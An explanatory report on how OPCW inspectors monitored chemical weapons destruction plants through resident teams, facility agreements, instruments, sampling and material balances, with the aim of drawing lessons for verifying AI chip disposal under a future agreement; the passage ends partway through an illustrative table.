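# Continuous inspector presence at chemical weapons destruction plants, and what it suggests for AI chip sites

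## Why the Chemical Weapons Convention put inspectors in the plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, implements the treaty. It stationed inspectors at the destruction plants from the late 1990s until 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed what OPCW (2023) confirmed was the last weapon in the declared stockpiles. Rotating teams stayed for as long as a plant was destroying weapons and monitored the work in person and through instruments.

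An international agreement on artificial intelligence could give inspectors a similar task. They might have to confirm that a state has destroyed its AI chips (the processors used in large numbers to train and run advanced models), is keeping them in storage, or is running them only for permitted work.

### The organisation and the stockpiles

The OPCW has three organs. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which has the final word. A smaller elected body, the Executive Council, oversees the running of the treaty between the Conference's sessions. The permanent staff, including the inspectors, make up the Technical Secretariat. For a destruction plant, the Secretariat drafts the inspection plan and sends the inspectors, and the Council reviews and approves the plan. If the Council cannot settle a difficulty with the state concerned, the matter goes to the Conference.

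Eight members, known as possessor states, declared stockpiles. OPCW (2024) lists Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and a country that asked the organisation not to name it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, identifies that country as South Korea. Together the eight declared 72,304 tonnes of chemicals. The Center puts the number of containers at 8.6 million, an average of just over eight kilograms of agent in each. Inspectors therefore faced millions of mostly small objects, along with some bulk tanks.

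Russia and the United States held about 94 per cent of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpile. Russia had 39,967 tonnes, according to the figure OPCW (2017) gave when Russia finished destroying its weapons. The United States had declared 27,770 tonnes of the most dangerous category, according to OPCW's *Overall Progress with Respect to the Destruction of the Remaining Chemical Weapons* (2021). *Celebrating a milestone*, an article from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that the Russian figure counts only the chemical agent, not the weight of shells and bombs. The agents included the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX, the blister agents mustard and lewisite, and the choking gas phosgene, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*.

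Other stockpiles were far smaller. India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulfur mustard in June 1997, according to *Chemical weapon proliferation* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Albania joined the Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, contains the detailed rules for destroying these stocks. Part IV(A) divides weapons into three categories and sets a timetable for each. The categories depend partly on Schedule 1, the treaty's list of chemicals that have few or no uses except as weapons.

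| Category | What it covers | Total declared | Original timetable, from the treaty's entry into force for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, with their parts and components | 70,494 tonnes | Start within two years, finish within ten |
| 2 | Weapons based on any other chemical, with their parts and components | 1,811 tonnes | Start within one year, finish within five |
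| 3 | Unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment designed specifically for using chemical weapons | 417,833 items | Start within one year, finish within five |

A possessor state had to destroy at least 1 per cent of its Category 1 stock by the end of the third year, 20 per cent by the end of the fifth, 45 per cent by the end of the seventh and all of it by the end of the tenth. For the treaty's first members, the final deadline was 29 April 2007, and both Russia and the United States missed it by many years.

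The steps had a security purpose. The annex describes the order of destruction as one of "levelling out" that takes into account each state's interest in undiminished security during the destruction period. Neither Moscow nor Washington wanted to be disarmed while the other still had a usable arsenal. But a promise to destroy 20 or 45 per cent reassures a rival only if somebody reliable checks progress along the way, and an inspection at the end would have come too late.

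### What a later visit could not recover

Under continuous presence, inspectors stay on site in rotating teams for as long as the monitored activity runs. Under periodic inspection, they visit for a limited time, then rely on records, seals or instruments until they return. Instrument monitoring uses cameras, seals, flow meters and other sensors that keep recording whether or not an inspector is present. It can accompany either approach, and some governments hoped it might largely replace resident inspectors.

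The Convention uses periodic inspection for storage depots, where weapons wait for destruction. These inspections are meant to detect any removal of weapons, which is easier because stored weapons normally stay in place. If a depot held 1,000 shells in March and holds 990 in September, a recount shows the loss. A broken seal on a bunker door shows that someone has been inside.

Verification has different aims at a destruction plant. Under paragraph 50 of Part IV(A), it must confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons before they are destroyed, and then confirm that the plant has destroyed them. An inspector can establish what the shells contain and how many there are only while they are whole. Workers then open each shell, drain the agent into a holding tank and send the metal body for separate treatment. Proof of destruction appears only at the end of the process, as ash, treated liquid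 or cut metal (the end-products), when the shells that the inspector counted no longer exist.

Suppose an inspector counts 1,000 filled shells, leaves, and comes back a month later to find 1,000 cut shell bodies and a tank of neutralised liquid. The inspector can't tell from the metal whether every shell was still full when it reached the plant, or from the liquid whether the plant neutralised all of the agent or only nine-tenths of it, with the rest in drums somewhere else. The state under inspection wrote the plant records that might settle the question, so it could have falsified them.

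What the inspector needs is a material balance, an account that has to close:

stock at the start + deliveries = amount destroyed + stock remaining + unexplained difference

A large unexplained difference between the amount of agent delivered and the amount destroyed is a warning of error or theft. An independent party has to measure both amounts as the material goes through, because neither can be measured afterwards. That party also has to confirm that the agent entering the reactor is the agent that came out of the shells. These needs are the main reason for continuous presence, and they come more from the nature of the process than from distrust of the state running the plant. The annex refers to assurance against diversion as well as assurance that destruction is complete because a plant could run perfectly while weapons were being diverted from it.

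In principle, reliable sensors at every point where material enters, moves or leaves could provide the same account without a human inspector. The Convention's negotiators spent a good part of the 1980s considering that possibility.

### People or sensors: the argument in the 1980s

Governments negotiated the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), which the University of Saskatchewan prepared under contract, collects much of what they proposed there about inspectors.

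The United States set out an illustrative procedure in 1983, using its Chemical Agent Munitions Disposal System, a destruction facility, as the example. It held that instruments would reduce the inspectors' workload, but that inspectors still had to be present continuously during operations. It wanted at least two inspectors on each operating shift and one during regular maintenance, and put the minimum for the whole facility at three, with slightly more to cover absences. That total seems to assume one operating shift a day, since a plant running three shifts would need six inspectors even without allowing for absences.

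Sweden studied the same facility and reached a more qualified view in 1984. It accepted that continuous inspection would be necessary if a state built a plant without planning for verification. Engineers could modify such a plant so that sensors and periodic visits would be enough, with a small risk that some activity would go unnoticed. It would be better to plan for verification from the construction stage. Inspectors would then check the building against its drawings, attend the start of destruction to compare their readings with those of the national operators, and return for long stoppages and for some unscheduled visits each year. Sensor data would travel to the international body over tamper-proof links, with a copy stored on site for visiting inspectors to check. Sweden conceded that much technical work remained before anyone could do without continuous inspection.

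Also in 1984, France wanted inspectors present whenever a state took munitions out of storage for destruction. It also wanted continuous on-site monitoring of the destruction process, without interference in the plant's work. By April 1985, the chairman of the relevant working group could report that inspection would be continuous for "supertoxic lethal chemicals", the class that includes nerve agents, and while workers drained and destroyed filled munitions. Delegations still disagreed about whether a quota of visits, or inspection of certain key stages, might be enough for less dangerous chemicals.

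The Canadian study listed the possible combinations of place (remote, near the site, on the site), frequency (once, at random, periodically, continuously) and equipment, then eliminated those that would not work. For destruction plants, it rejected monitoring by satellite or from outside the fence, because neither would let inspectors check the blueprints or the process, draw up a material balance or rule out a hidden store of weapons inside. This left only on-site inspection and sampling.

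The Canadian Government was less enthusiastic about instruments than Sweden. It argued that equipment would not remove the need for inspections, because the organisation's own staff would have to install, check and service it, and in a few cases those visits might intrude on the plant more than ordinary inspection would. At best, instruments would allow a smaller inspectorate in exchange for more technicians and higher capital costs. The study still listed random inspection as an alternative to continuous inspection for plants that handled large quantities and could readily be fitted with instruments. It prescribed continuous inspection without an alternative only for plants that would destroy small amounts in a short time or could not readily be fitted with the equipment. The case for resident inspectors therefore rested partly on a judgement about the sensors available at the time.

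The study gave no staffing total of its own. The number of inspectors would depend on the number and size of sites, how long operations lasted, and how much time inspectors spent on travel and training, and firmer figures would have to wait for trial inspections. Apart from the American minimum of three inspectors per facility, the main estimate it cited was a Dutch one from 1984, which called for a permanent staff of at least 50 inspectors and 90 support staff, plus up to 115 inspectors and about 100 support staff for the first ten years. These numbers covered all inspections under the treaty, including those of the civilian chemical industry. The ten-year supplement is the better guide to the staff needed to monitor destruction, since the Dutch expected states to eliminate their stockpiles and production plants in that period. The Dutch estimate was rough, and the OPCW's later experience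 is a better basis for planning.

Both governments also expected the job to be hard to fill. The Dutch paper cited the hardship of living at remote sites. Canada questioned why a well-qualified engineer would stay in work that might prove "repetitive, boring, and frustrating", and its study suggested that companies and research institutes lend people for a few years at a time.

### From the bilateral accord to the treaty text

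The United States and the Soviet Union, the two main holders of chemical weapons, reached agreement before other countries did. They concluded a memorandum of understanding in 1989, and on 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord in Washington. The accord required each side to stop producing chemical weapons, begin destruction before 1993 and cut its stockpile to no more than 5,000 tons of agent by the end of 2002. The two governments would exchange data on their stockpiles and allow on-site inspections to confirm destruction. They also pledged to support a global ban.

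The accord demanded less than the Convention, which lets states keep no chemical weapons. The accord mattered for verification because the two countries with the most to hide had accepted, at least in principle, that foreign inspectors could enter their destruction sites. According to SIPRI, experience from the 1989 and 1990 agreements partly informs how states declare weapons to the OPCW and how the OPCW verifies their destruction.

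The Convention's negotiators decided to require both inspectors and sensors. Under paragraph 59 of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the agreement for each destruction plant must provide for "continuous monitoring with on-site instruments and physical presence of inspectors". The annex makes no exception for plants with unusually good instruments. Paragraph 65 gives inspectors access during the entire active phase of destruction. These requirements went further than Sweden's plan for sensors and visits.

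Paragraph 65 grants a right of access but does not require the OPCW to have someone in the plant at every hour. In the United States, the OPCW used that right fully or almost fully. Malay Mail (2022) reported an OPCW statement that its inspectors were monitoring American destruction "24/7". The OPCW said it verified destruction in 2023, the last year of the work, through the continuous presence of inspectors, along with monitoring and recording equipment and a review of the plants' documents. The annex also entitles inspectors to unimpeded access to all parts of a destruction plant. It leaves the detailed inspection procedures to the facility agreement, a contract between the OPCW and a state that sets the inspection rules for one site.

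## Agreeing access and installing instruments before a plant starts

Even when inspectors have unimpeded access to a working chemical plant, the state and the OPCW must still agree where inspectors may stand, which gauges they may read, who draws the samples, and what happens if a camera fails. Under the Convention, the two were expected to settle these matters before a plant destroyed its first weapon and to record the results in two documents. The facility agreement covers standing arrangements such as escorts and laboratory procedures, while the verification plan lists what inspectors will check and how. In March 2014, the Executive Council took separate decisions on the facility agreement (OPCW, *Facility Agreement with the Russian Federation Regarding On-Site Inspections*, 2014) and the verification plan for Russia's plant at Kizner. OPCW (2014) described the plan as complementing the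 agreement's procedures.

### The timetable for a new plant

Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, sets a timetable for plants that started work at least 390 days after the treaty entered into force. Part III, *General Provisions for Verification Measures Pursuant to Articles IV, V and VI*, sets the deadline for the facility agreement. All the periods are minimums, so the parties could begin earlier.

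| Time before operations begin | Step | Who can object, and where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline left to the Conference | The state submits detailed design information | The Secretariat can raise doubts about the design with the state |
| 270 days | The Secretariat sends the state a draft verification plan | The state comments; unresolved differences go to the Executive Council |
| 240 days | The Secretariat makes an initial visit | Both sides try to settle problems on site and set dates for dealing with the rest |
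| 180 days | The state and the OPCW complete the facility agreement; the Council completes its review of the plan | Any Council member can object; the Council consults the state, then refers unresolved matters to the Conference |
| 60 days | Inspectors gain access to install and test equipment and review the finished plant | The state and the Secretariat can agree changes to the facility agreement |

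The design information lets the Secretariat plan its inspections. A state must provide process drawings, piping and instrumentation drawings, and specifications for the equipment that drains the munitions, holds the drained agent and destroys it. It also provides flow rates, temperatures, pressures and the plant's capacity for each type of weapon. It submits operating manuals, environmental permits, a description of the inspectors' living quarters and any verification measures it wants to suggest. The Secretariat can use the flow rates and capacities to estimate how much agent should pass a given point in a day, and so what readings to expect there.

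Sweden argued in 1984 that states should plan for verification from the construction stage, and Part IV(A) partly adopts this idea. A state must build its plant so that inspectors can verify the process, and the Secretariat can consult the state about a design that would make this difficult. The annex gives the Secretariat no power to reject a design, but the Secretariat has leverage later, when it makes its recommendation on the plan to the Council.

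On the initial visit, inspectors compare the plant with the drawings. OPCW's *Guidelines on Detailed Procedures for Verification and for the Conduct of Inspections* (1997) allows them to confirm the plant's position by map or satellite navigation, check the system that carries the agent, and judge whether the process can destroy the agent to the promised standard. They also discuss where to take samples, how far they can use the operator's own process monitoring for verification, and where they will need closed-circuit television. Talks on the facility agreement begin during the visit. The guidelines limit the temporary holding area, where weapons wait to enter the process, to what the plant can destroy in a week of normal operation. Any larger store comes under the inspection rules for storage depots.

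If everyone keeps to the minimum periods, the Secretariat and the state have only 60 days after the initial visit to revise the plan, finish the facility agreement and get the plan through the Council. The plan takes effect only if no Council member objects, so a single government can delay it.

In practice, a plant could open before the Council had approved its facility agreement and verification plan. In April 2007, OPCW (2007) reported that inspectors were already verifying destruction at Maradykovsky in Russia while both documents were still before the Council. The Secretariat and Russia had agreed the texts, and the inspectors were working from them. The Council's review should have ended at least six months before the plant opened.

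States can also object to individual inspectors. Under Part II of the annex, *General Rules of Verification*, the Secretariat sends every member a list of the inspectors it proposes. A state has 30 days from acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, and need not give a reason. It can withdraw its acceptance later, but this takes effect only after 30 days. It can't remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of that inspection. If refusals leave the Secretariat short of inspectors, its Director-General takes the matter to the Council.

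In the last 60 days before opening, inspectors supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. They also carry out a final engineering review to check that the finished process matches the design the state submitted. According to the OPCW guidelines, they confirm the sampling points, calibrate laboratory equipment where necessary, and judge whether the planned opening date is realistic. If the tests expose a gap, there is still time to change the facility agreement or ask for more equipment.

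### Plants already running in 1997

A plant that was already destroying weapons when the treaty took effect could not go through nine months of preparation without a long shutdown, which would have delayed the destruction that the treaty required. The negotiators therefore provided transitional arrangements for these plants and for any that started within the first year. OPCW's *Recommendations for Guidelines for Transitional Verification Arrangements* (1997) counts the deadlines in days from entry into force. For the treaty's first members, they fell on these dates:

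| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 May 1997 | The state submits its design information |
| 8 June 1997 | Inspectors make their initial visit |
| 28 June 1997 | The state and the OPCW complete the transitional agreement |
| 28 July 1997 | Inspectors begin their stay at the plant |
| 27 August 1997 | The Secretariat submits a draft inspection plan |
| 25 November 1997 | The two sides complete the permanent facility agreement and inspection plan |
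| 24 May 1998 | Systematic verification begins under the permanent rules |

Inspectors visited the American plant at Tooele, Utah, on 1–4 June 1997, within the limit. The schedule still allowed a plant to operate under the treaty for up to 90 days before inspectors had to be stationed there.

The Council approved these arrangements under a decision recorded in OPCW (1997). The guidelines required it to check that the arrangements would not hamper destruction already under way and were complete and consistent enough for inspectors to confirm what the plant had destroyed. These aims could conflict, because fitting a new sensor may mean stopping the process.

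Part IV(A) settled the conflict with time limits. A working plant had to stop while inspectors installed and tested their equipment, but only for as long as necessary and for at most 60 days. The initial visit was limited to five days and 15 people, and the operator did not have to decontaminate the building beforehand. If a plant was due to close within two years of the treaty taking effect for its state, Part III allowed the Council to decide that the transitional arrangements were sufficient.

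The models for permanent facility agreements arrived late. Part III requires these agreements to follow models that the Conference has approved, but the Conference had not approved one for destruction plants when the first agreements fell due in November 1997. It adopted a model for storage depots in June 1999, in OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Storage Facilities* (1999). Members discussed a draft for destruction plants that summer but did not reach agreement, and the Conference asked the Council to keep working on it. The Conference adopted the model for destruction plants in May 2000, in OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000).

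### Whose instruments, and who tests them

The OPCW can install its own instruments, and inspectors can also use those the operator uses to run the plant. OPCW equipment must come from a list the Conference has approved. Under the *General Rules of Verification*, the Secretariat keeps custody of the equipment, calibrates it and protects it against alteration. The state can check each item when the inspectors enter the country, and can exclude anything that does not match its description or lacks the right papers.

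Part III gives the Secretariat a right to have continuous monitoring instruments and seals installed, in line with the facility agreement. The OPCW model agreement names the places where inspectors may want equipment, including the holding area, the area where workers take munitions apart, the chemical process and the waste streams. But it narrows the right considerably by making installation "subject to the agreement of the inspected State Party". A state could therefore refuse a particular sensor, though it would probably have to satisfy the Council that inspectors could verify destruction without it.

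The operator's instruments are already in place, and using them avoids cutting into pipes that carry nerve agent. But the state under inspection controls them. Part III therefore lets inspectors examine any of these instruments they intend to use and have them tested in their presence, so they can confirm that a flow meter, for example, reads correctly. The state has the same right over instruments the inspectors bring, so it can check that a device in a military plant collects only what the two sides have agreed.

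Part IV(A) also allows inspectors to use data from the plant's routine operations, with "appropriate data authentication". Authenticating a reading means confirming that it came from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered it since. The annex does not prescribe a method, and the agreements rely on calibration records, tamper-proof seals and boxes, and sealed recorders. Calibration shows that a meter was accurate on the day of the test, and an intact seal suggests that nobody has opened it since, but neither can show that all the agent is flowing through the metered pipe. Inspectors have to check that by comparing the pipework with the drawings.

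Under Part III, a state must also tell the Secretariat immediately about any event at the plant, such as a power cut, that affects or may affect the monitoring system. The state and the Secretariat then work to restore the system and, if necessary, arrange a temporary substitute. During each inspection, inspectors confirm that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the seals. The Secretariat can also send people to maintain or replace the equipment.

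If the monitoring system shows an anomaly, the Secretariat proceeds as follows:

1. It reports the problem to the state as soon as it detects it, and the state must help to resolve it.
2. It immediately tries to determine whether the cause is faulty equipment or something happening at the plant.
3. If this leaves the matter unresolved, it must immediately establish the actual situation, by inspecting the site if necessary.

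Remote sensors are much more useful when someone nearby can investigate their readings. Suppose a gauge shows that 50 litres of agent have left a holding tank, but the meter on the pipe to the reactor shows no flow. Resident inspectors can have the gauge tested and look at the tank the same day. A team based abroad would take longer, because under the ordinary rules the state gets at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors land and up to 12 hours more to bring them to the site. By then the missing agent could be far away.

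### What the Pueblo agreement fixes

The United States destroyed some of its mustard-filled munitions at Pueblo, Colorado, in a small installation called the Explosive Destruction System. Workers placed munitions in a sealed vessel, cut them open with explosive charges and treated the agent with a chemical reagent. The Council approved the facility agreement in July 2014. The revised version in OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) has 19 sections and 32 attachments and is more than 90 pages long.

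The inspectors' base was a "Treaty Trailer" with office furniture, telephone lines, a refrigerator and a filing cabinet of no more than five drawers. They could lock and seal it when they left. They could telephone or fax OPCW headquarters, but the Americans provided no internet connection for the inspectors' computers. American escorts arranged hotel-style rooms in or near Pueblo, drove the inspectors to and from the site, and marked out a local area where the inspectors could travel without escorts.

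Five cameras were for the inspectors' use only. Two watched the vessel doors inside the enclosures where destruction took place, and the others covered the entry gate, the temporary holding area and an approach to the site. A recorder in the trailer, which the inspectors could seal, held about seven days of footage. The agreement also lists 11 process cameras, which sent pictures to the trailer as well. Plant staff controlled these, and inspectors had to ask through their escorts for a different view. If a camera failed, the Americans had to tell the inspectors promptly and help them watch in person or by some other means until it worked again.

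All 16 cameras belonged to the United States. The attachment reserved for the OPCW's own installed instruments reads "Not applicable at this time". The inspectors brought portable equipment, including seals, measuring tapes and hand-held chemical detectors, but depended on their host's hardware for continuous monitoring. Their safeguards were the seals, the calibration records and the ability to inspect in person.

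According to the OPCW text, escorts accompanied inspectors at all times on the site. Inspectors could enter areas containing chemical agent only if they had the right protective equipment, medical clearance and training. The agreement treats training for entry into toxic areas as optional, on the grounds that the cameras gave an adequate view. American safety staff could close an area to inspectors if they offered another way to do the same check. They could also refuse an activity they considered dangerous, but they had to explain why and propose an alternative, and the inspectors recorded the refusal in their report. Inspectors could also decline a task that exposed them to an unacceptable risk.

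The two sides negotiated closely, down to how photographs were taken. An inspector framed the picture, and an American representative checked that it showed only the agreed object before pressing the shutter. Each side signed and kept a print. The Americans also kept the memory card and the printer's ink cartridge.

The plant had to produce a list of routine records within 24 hours of a request. These included shipment notices, inventory forms, daily operations reports, video recordings, laboratory results and a memorandum confirming each destruction. Interviews were harder to obtain. The treaty gives inspectors the right to interview any of a plant's staff in the presence of the state's representatives. At Pueblo, American officials told employees that they could decline without penalty, so in effect inspectors could only request an interview. A senior member of the plant's staff sat in,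 the government could require a lawyer to attend, and nobody could record the conversation.

Under Part IV(A), inspectors may ask for samples from any munition at a plant, but the Pueblo system couldn't draw agent from a shell before the explosion. The agreement substituted tests on the liquid waste. Two chemicals in it, 1,4-thioxane and 1,4-dithiane, indicate that the shell held mustard, because the agent leaves them behind when it breaks down. The OPCW also accepted samples of agent from similar weapons at the larger plant nearby. This evidence is weaker than a sample from the shell itself because it can indicate the type of agent but not how much was inside.

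Inspectors could stay through a planned stoppage unless the Americans expected it to last more than 120 days. After a longer stoppage, the Americans had to give at least 10 days' notice before restarting, but they could restart even if the OPCW had not got its inspectors back in time.

Changes to the main text needed the Council's approval, but authorised representatives of the two sides could revise most of the attachments themselves. They could therefore move a camera or update a safety rule without going back to the Council, where any member might object. Either side could withdraw its consent to a revision within 30 days.

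### Disagreements over access

The Pueblo agreement sets out how to handle disagreements at several levels. If the Americans refused a request for a sample, they had to explain why in writing, and the explanation went into the inspectors' report. Inspectors could ask for a repeat analysis if a result did not fit the agreed end-product. One portion of each sample they specifically requested served as a backup in case either side disputed the first analysis. Questions the two sides could not settle on site also went into the report, and disputes about the meaning of the agreement fell under the Convention's general article on settling disputes. The inspectors' reports go to the OPCW and the state concerned, which may be why few quarrels inside the plants have become public.

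More is known about arguments in the Council. An American diplomatic cable from June 2003, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* collection, describes a dispute over the plant at Aberdeen, Maryland. The plant neutralised its agent and sent the resulting liquid to a commercial DuPont works in New Jersey for final treatment. The United States had declared the DuPont works part of the destruction plant for the sake of transparency, which opened it to inspection.

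Russia refused to join a consensus on Aberdeen's facility agreement and verification plan. Its representative, Viacheslav Kulebyakin, feared the precedent, though Russia had no complaint about access to the American site. He said Russian law allowed no more than six destruction plants, so Russia could not declare all the commercial plants to which it intended to send similar liquid. The Americans replied that Russia had already promised, in return for $160 million in aid, to treat the liquid from its nerve agents at Shchuch'ye, a plant the United States was helping to fund. Kulebyakin answered that the official who signed the promise had not told his colleagues, and that Russia would seek other arrangements. The meeting ended without a settlement.

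Because plans and agreements passed by consensus, governments lobbied one another in private. At a reception in September 2007, according to another cable published by Scoop, American diplomats asked the Russian delegation to allow approval of the first facility agreement for an American industrial plant, a civilian chemical site belonging to Ciba. The Council then approved the agreement without discussion.

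## Following a weapon from delivery to waste

Once the agreements and instruments were in place, inspectors could follow weapons through a plant. Paragraphs 61 to 70 of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* set out a chain of checks that starts before a shipment leaves the storage depot and ends when the Technical Secretariat confirms how much the state has destroyed. The fullest published accounts of these checks come from two American sites. Pueblo had a large neutralisation plant as well as the small Explosive Destruction System. Blue Grass, in Kentucky, combined neutralisation with detonation chambers. Each plant had its own verification plan, so the details varied.

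### From the depot to the holding area

The state must give the inspectors' team leader written notice at least four hours before each shipment leaves the depot. The notice must list the types and quantities of weapons, any items that carry inspectors' tags, the means of transport, and the expected departure and arrival times. At this stage, inspectors have only the state's account of the shipment. Because they receive it before the truck leaves, they will know that something needs explaining if the truck arrives three hours late or ten shells short.

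Weapons sometimes went back to storage, for example when a plant shut down or could not safely process an item. At the Explosive Destruction System, OPCW required the same four hours' notice for these returns, except in an emergency, and inspectors could count the items before they left. Without that check, someone could easily divert weapons by claiming to return them to storage.

Inspectors must verify the inventory of each shipment before the plant destroys it. At the Explosive Destruction System, they could watch the delivery on camera, compare the shipping form with the notice, and enter the temporary holding area to count. The count would show whether any munitions had gone missing on the road or been swapped for another type. Some munitions arrived in overpacks, the sealed outer containers that hold leaking or damaged rounds, and the agreement did not allow anyone to open these just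 for a count. Inspectors therefore counted these containers first and saw the munitions inside only when workers unpacked them beside the destruction vessel.

The plant also received test munitions, which engineers used to try out the equipment. The Americans and the OPCW had agreed on a list of features that distinguished them from real weapons. Inspectors could keep an informal tally of test munitions, but could not include it in their reports or take it off the site. The tally's stated purpose was to avoid confusion, but it would also make it harder to feed a dummy into the process while a real shell went elsewhere.

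A separate count at the depot provided a check on the count at the plant. If 50 shells had left a bunker, the inspectors at the plant should have counted 50 arriving. The U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance* describes how staff at the Blue Grass depot and plant compared movement reports with shipping documents every week, even when nothing had moved. OPCW teams visiting the depot put on protective gear, counted the weapons in each bunker and compared the totals with the inventory database and the shipping papers.

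Weapons could wait in the holding area overnight or longer. At the Explosive Destruction System, inspectors could ask for the area to be sealed outside working hours, and they watched staff remove the seal in the morning. If workers had prepared a munition but could not destroy it that day, it could stay in the destruction vessel, and inspectors could have the vessel door sealed instead. Staff had to report any seal they broke by accident. If inspectors found a broken seal, they could check the camera recordings to see who had gone in and what that person had taken.

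### Confirming the agent

Counting shells does not show what is inside them, so inspectors may select munitions for sampling, either at the depot or in the plant's holding area, and attach a unique tag to each. The tags used at depots must show any attempt to remove or alter them. The state must provide a sample from each item tagged at a depot as soon as practically possible, and no later than the end of destruction operations.

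The method works because the inspectors choose the shells, so a state that had replaced the agent in some of them could not steer the inspectors towards good ones. Suppose 5 per cent of the shells in a large stock contain the wrong liquid. If inspectors tag 20 shells at random, they have a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one bad shell, and with 60 tags the chance rises to 95 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent of the shells are bad, 60 tags give a 26 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore likely to expose large-scale substitution but may well miss a few missing fills.

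At the Explosive Destruction System, plant staff normally took the samples with their own equipment while inspectors watched in person or by camera. Staff split each sample into three parts. The site laboratory tested one and reported within five working days. Inspectors could keep another for up to 60 days and send it to an outside laboratory chosen by the OPCW, and the Americans could keep the third. Inspectors could also ask the site laboratory to test an OPCW mixture of known composition, which would expose a badly calibrated or rigged instrument.

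Inspectors also need a weight to determine how much agent there was, and whether they can get one depends on how the plant destroys its weapons.

### Where each technology lets inspectors measure

The National Academies' *Systems and Technologies for the Treatment of Non-Stockpile Chemical Warfare Materiel* (2002) describes incineration at the American stockpile plants, where workers open the munitions, drain the agent and burn it. The agent enters the furnace as a liquid and leaves it as hot gas, so there is no finished batch to test. Inspectors can best measure the agent upstream, at the tank that holds it after draining and the pipe that carries it to the burner, where they can determine its weight, sample it and meter its flow. Furnace temperatures and exhaust monitors then indicate whether it burned properly. But if someone removed a tenth of the agent before it reached the tank, neither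 the ash nor the exhaust would show it.

Congress ordered a search for alternatives to incineration in 1996, and the programme chose chemical neutralisation for Pueblo and Blue Grass. OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2013) describes the Pueblo process. Robots first removed the fuze and the burster, the explosive charge that breaks the shell open. They then washed out the mustard with pressurised water. The plant mixed the mustard with more water and a caustic solution, which broke it down into a liquid called hydrolysate. Microbes in large tanks then digested the hydrolysate. Electric heaters kept the empty shell bodies at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 540 degrees Celsius) for 15 minutes to destroy any remaining mustard.

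With neutralisation, the best place to confirm destruction is the reactor, because the liquid can stay there until the laboratory has tested it. OPCW's *Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019) confirms that Pueblo sent hydrolysate on to the microbes only after analysis had shown that neutralisation was complete. Inspectors can watch a technician take the sample. Measuring the quantity of agent is harder. Pueblo washed the mustard out of the shells with water, so inspectors would need to know how much of the resulting mixture was water, since its weight alone would overstate the amount of agent.

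With neutralisation, material also leaves the account by more routes, because the parts of a weapon go to different places. Pueblo boxed up explosive components and sent them to Anniston, Alabama, where the OPCW verified their destruction. Blue Grass originally planned to treat its hydrolysate on site with very hot, pressurised water. It instead shipped the liquid to a commercial waste facility near Port Arthur, Texas, according to the *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) by PEO ACWA, the American defence office responsible for both plants.

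A detonation chamber destroys the munition whole. Workers put munitions on a tray, and machinery pushes it into a loading chamber, which rotates and drops it into an electrically heated vessel. The heat destroys the explosives and breaks down the agent. Filters and a second heating stage clean the resulting gas, and the scrap metal goes for recycling. In 2011, X-rays showed that the mustard in many Blue Grass shells had solidified and would be difficult to drain, so the site destroyed all 15,492 of its mustard shells this way.

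Because nobody opens the shell, inspectors have no drained agent to weigh or sample. Their main check has to be a count of whole munitions at the loading tray as they go in. A shell emptied beforehand would pass this count. Weighing or X-raying a random selection of shells before loading could remove much of this risk.

The Explosive Destruction System, which combined an explosion with chemical treatment, fell between these methods. Inspectors could count the munitions going in, monitor the vessel's pressure and temperature, and check the liquid that came out. The agreed end point was a liquid containing less than 0.1 per cent agent by weight. Testing the liquid checked whether the agent had been destroyed, but did not measure how much had gone in.

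All of these processes were slow enough for an inspector to follow with a camera feed and a tally sheet. The OPCW gives a rate of about six rounds an hour for a detonation chamber running day and night. Pueblo's main plant started at about 125 munitions a day and later reached around 300, which is about one every five minutes if spread over 24 hours.

### Metal, vehicles and leftovers

Inspectors also check that the metal parts can't become weapons again, because heating a shell body removes the agent but may leave the body fit to refill. At the Explosive Destruction System, the two sides accepted that the cutting charges did enough damage, and inspectors could confirm the damage in person, from photographs or on camera. If cut metal stayed in the vessel overnight, inspectors could have the vessel sealed. Counting the bodies gives inspectors another figure to compare with the number of shells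 received.

The annex also lets inspectors verify the integrity of the whole plant by looking for ways to bypass the process. At the Explosive Destruction System, they could have seals put on unused gates, pipes and wiring. They could ask to search any vehicle leaving the site, and the vehicle had to wait until they released it. When no inspector was on site, they could review recordings of the gate. These checks guard against someone draining agent into a drum before it reaches the reactor and driving the drum away.

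Some agent remains in munitions after draining, even when a plant follows the rules. At Blue Grass, drained rocket warheads still held small amounts of the nerve agents sarin or VX, and staff stored the warheads in containers. OPCW inspectors tracked them until the site destroyed the last one on 11 September 2025, more than two years after it destroyed the last declared weapon. Inspectors therefore need to account for residue separately, and may have to keep doing so long after the weapons are gone.

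### One batch in numbers

Pueblo's stock of 780,078 munitions contained 2,371 tonnes of mustard, an average of about 3 kilograms each. The table uses this average for two batches at an imaginary plant that drains its shells and can weigh the agent without any water mixed in. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Shells listed in the notice | 300 | 300 |
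| Shells counted on arrival | 300 | 300 |
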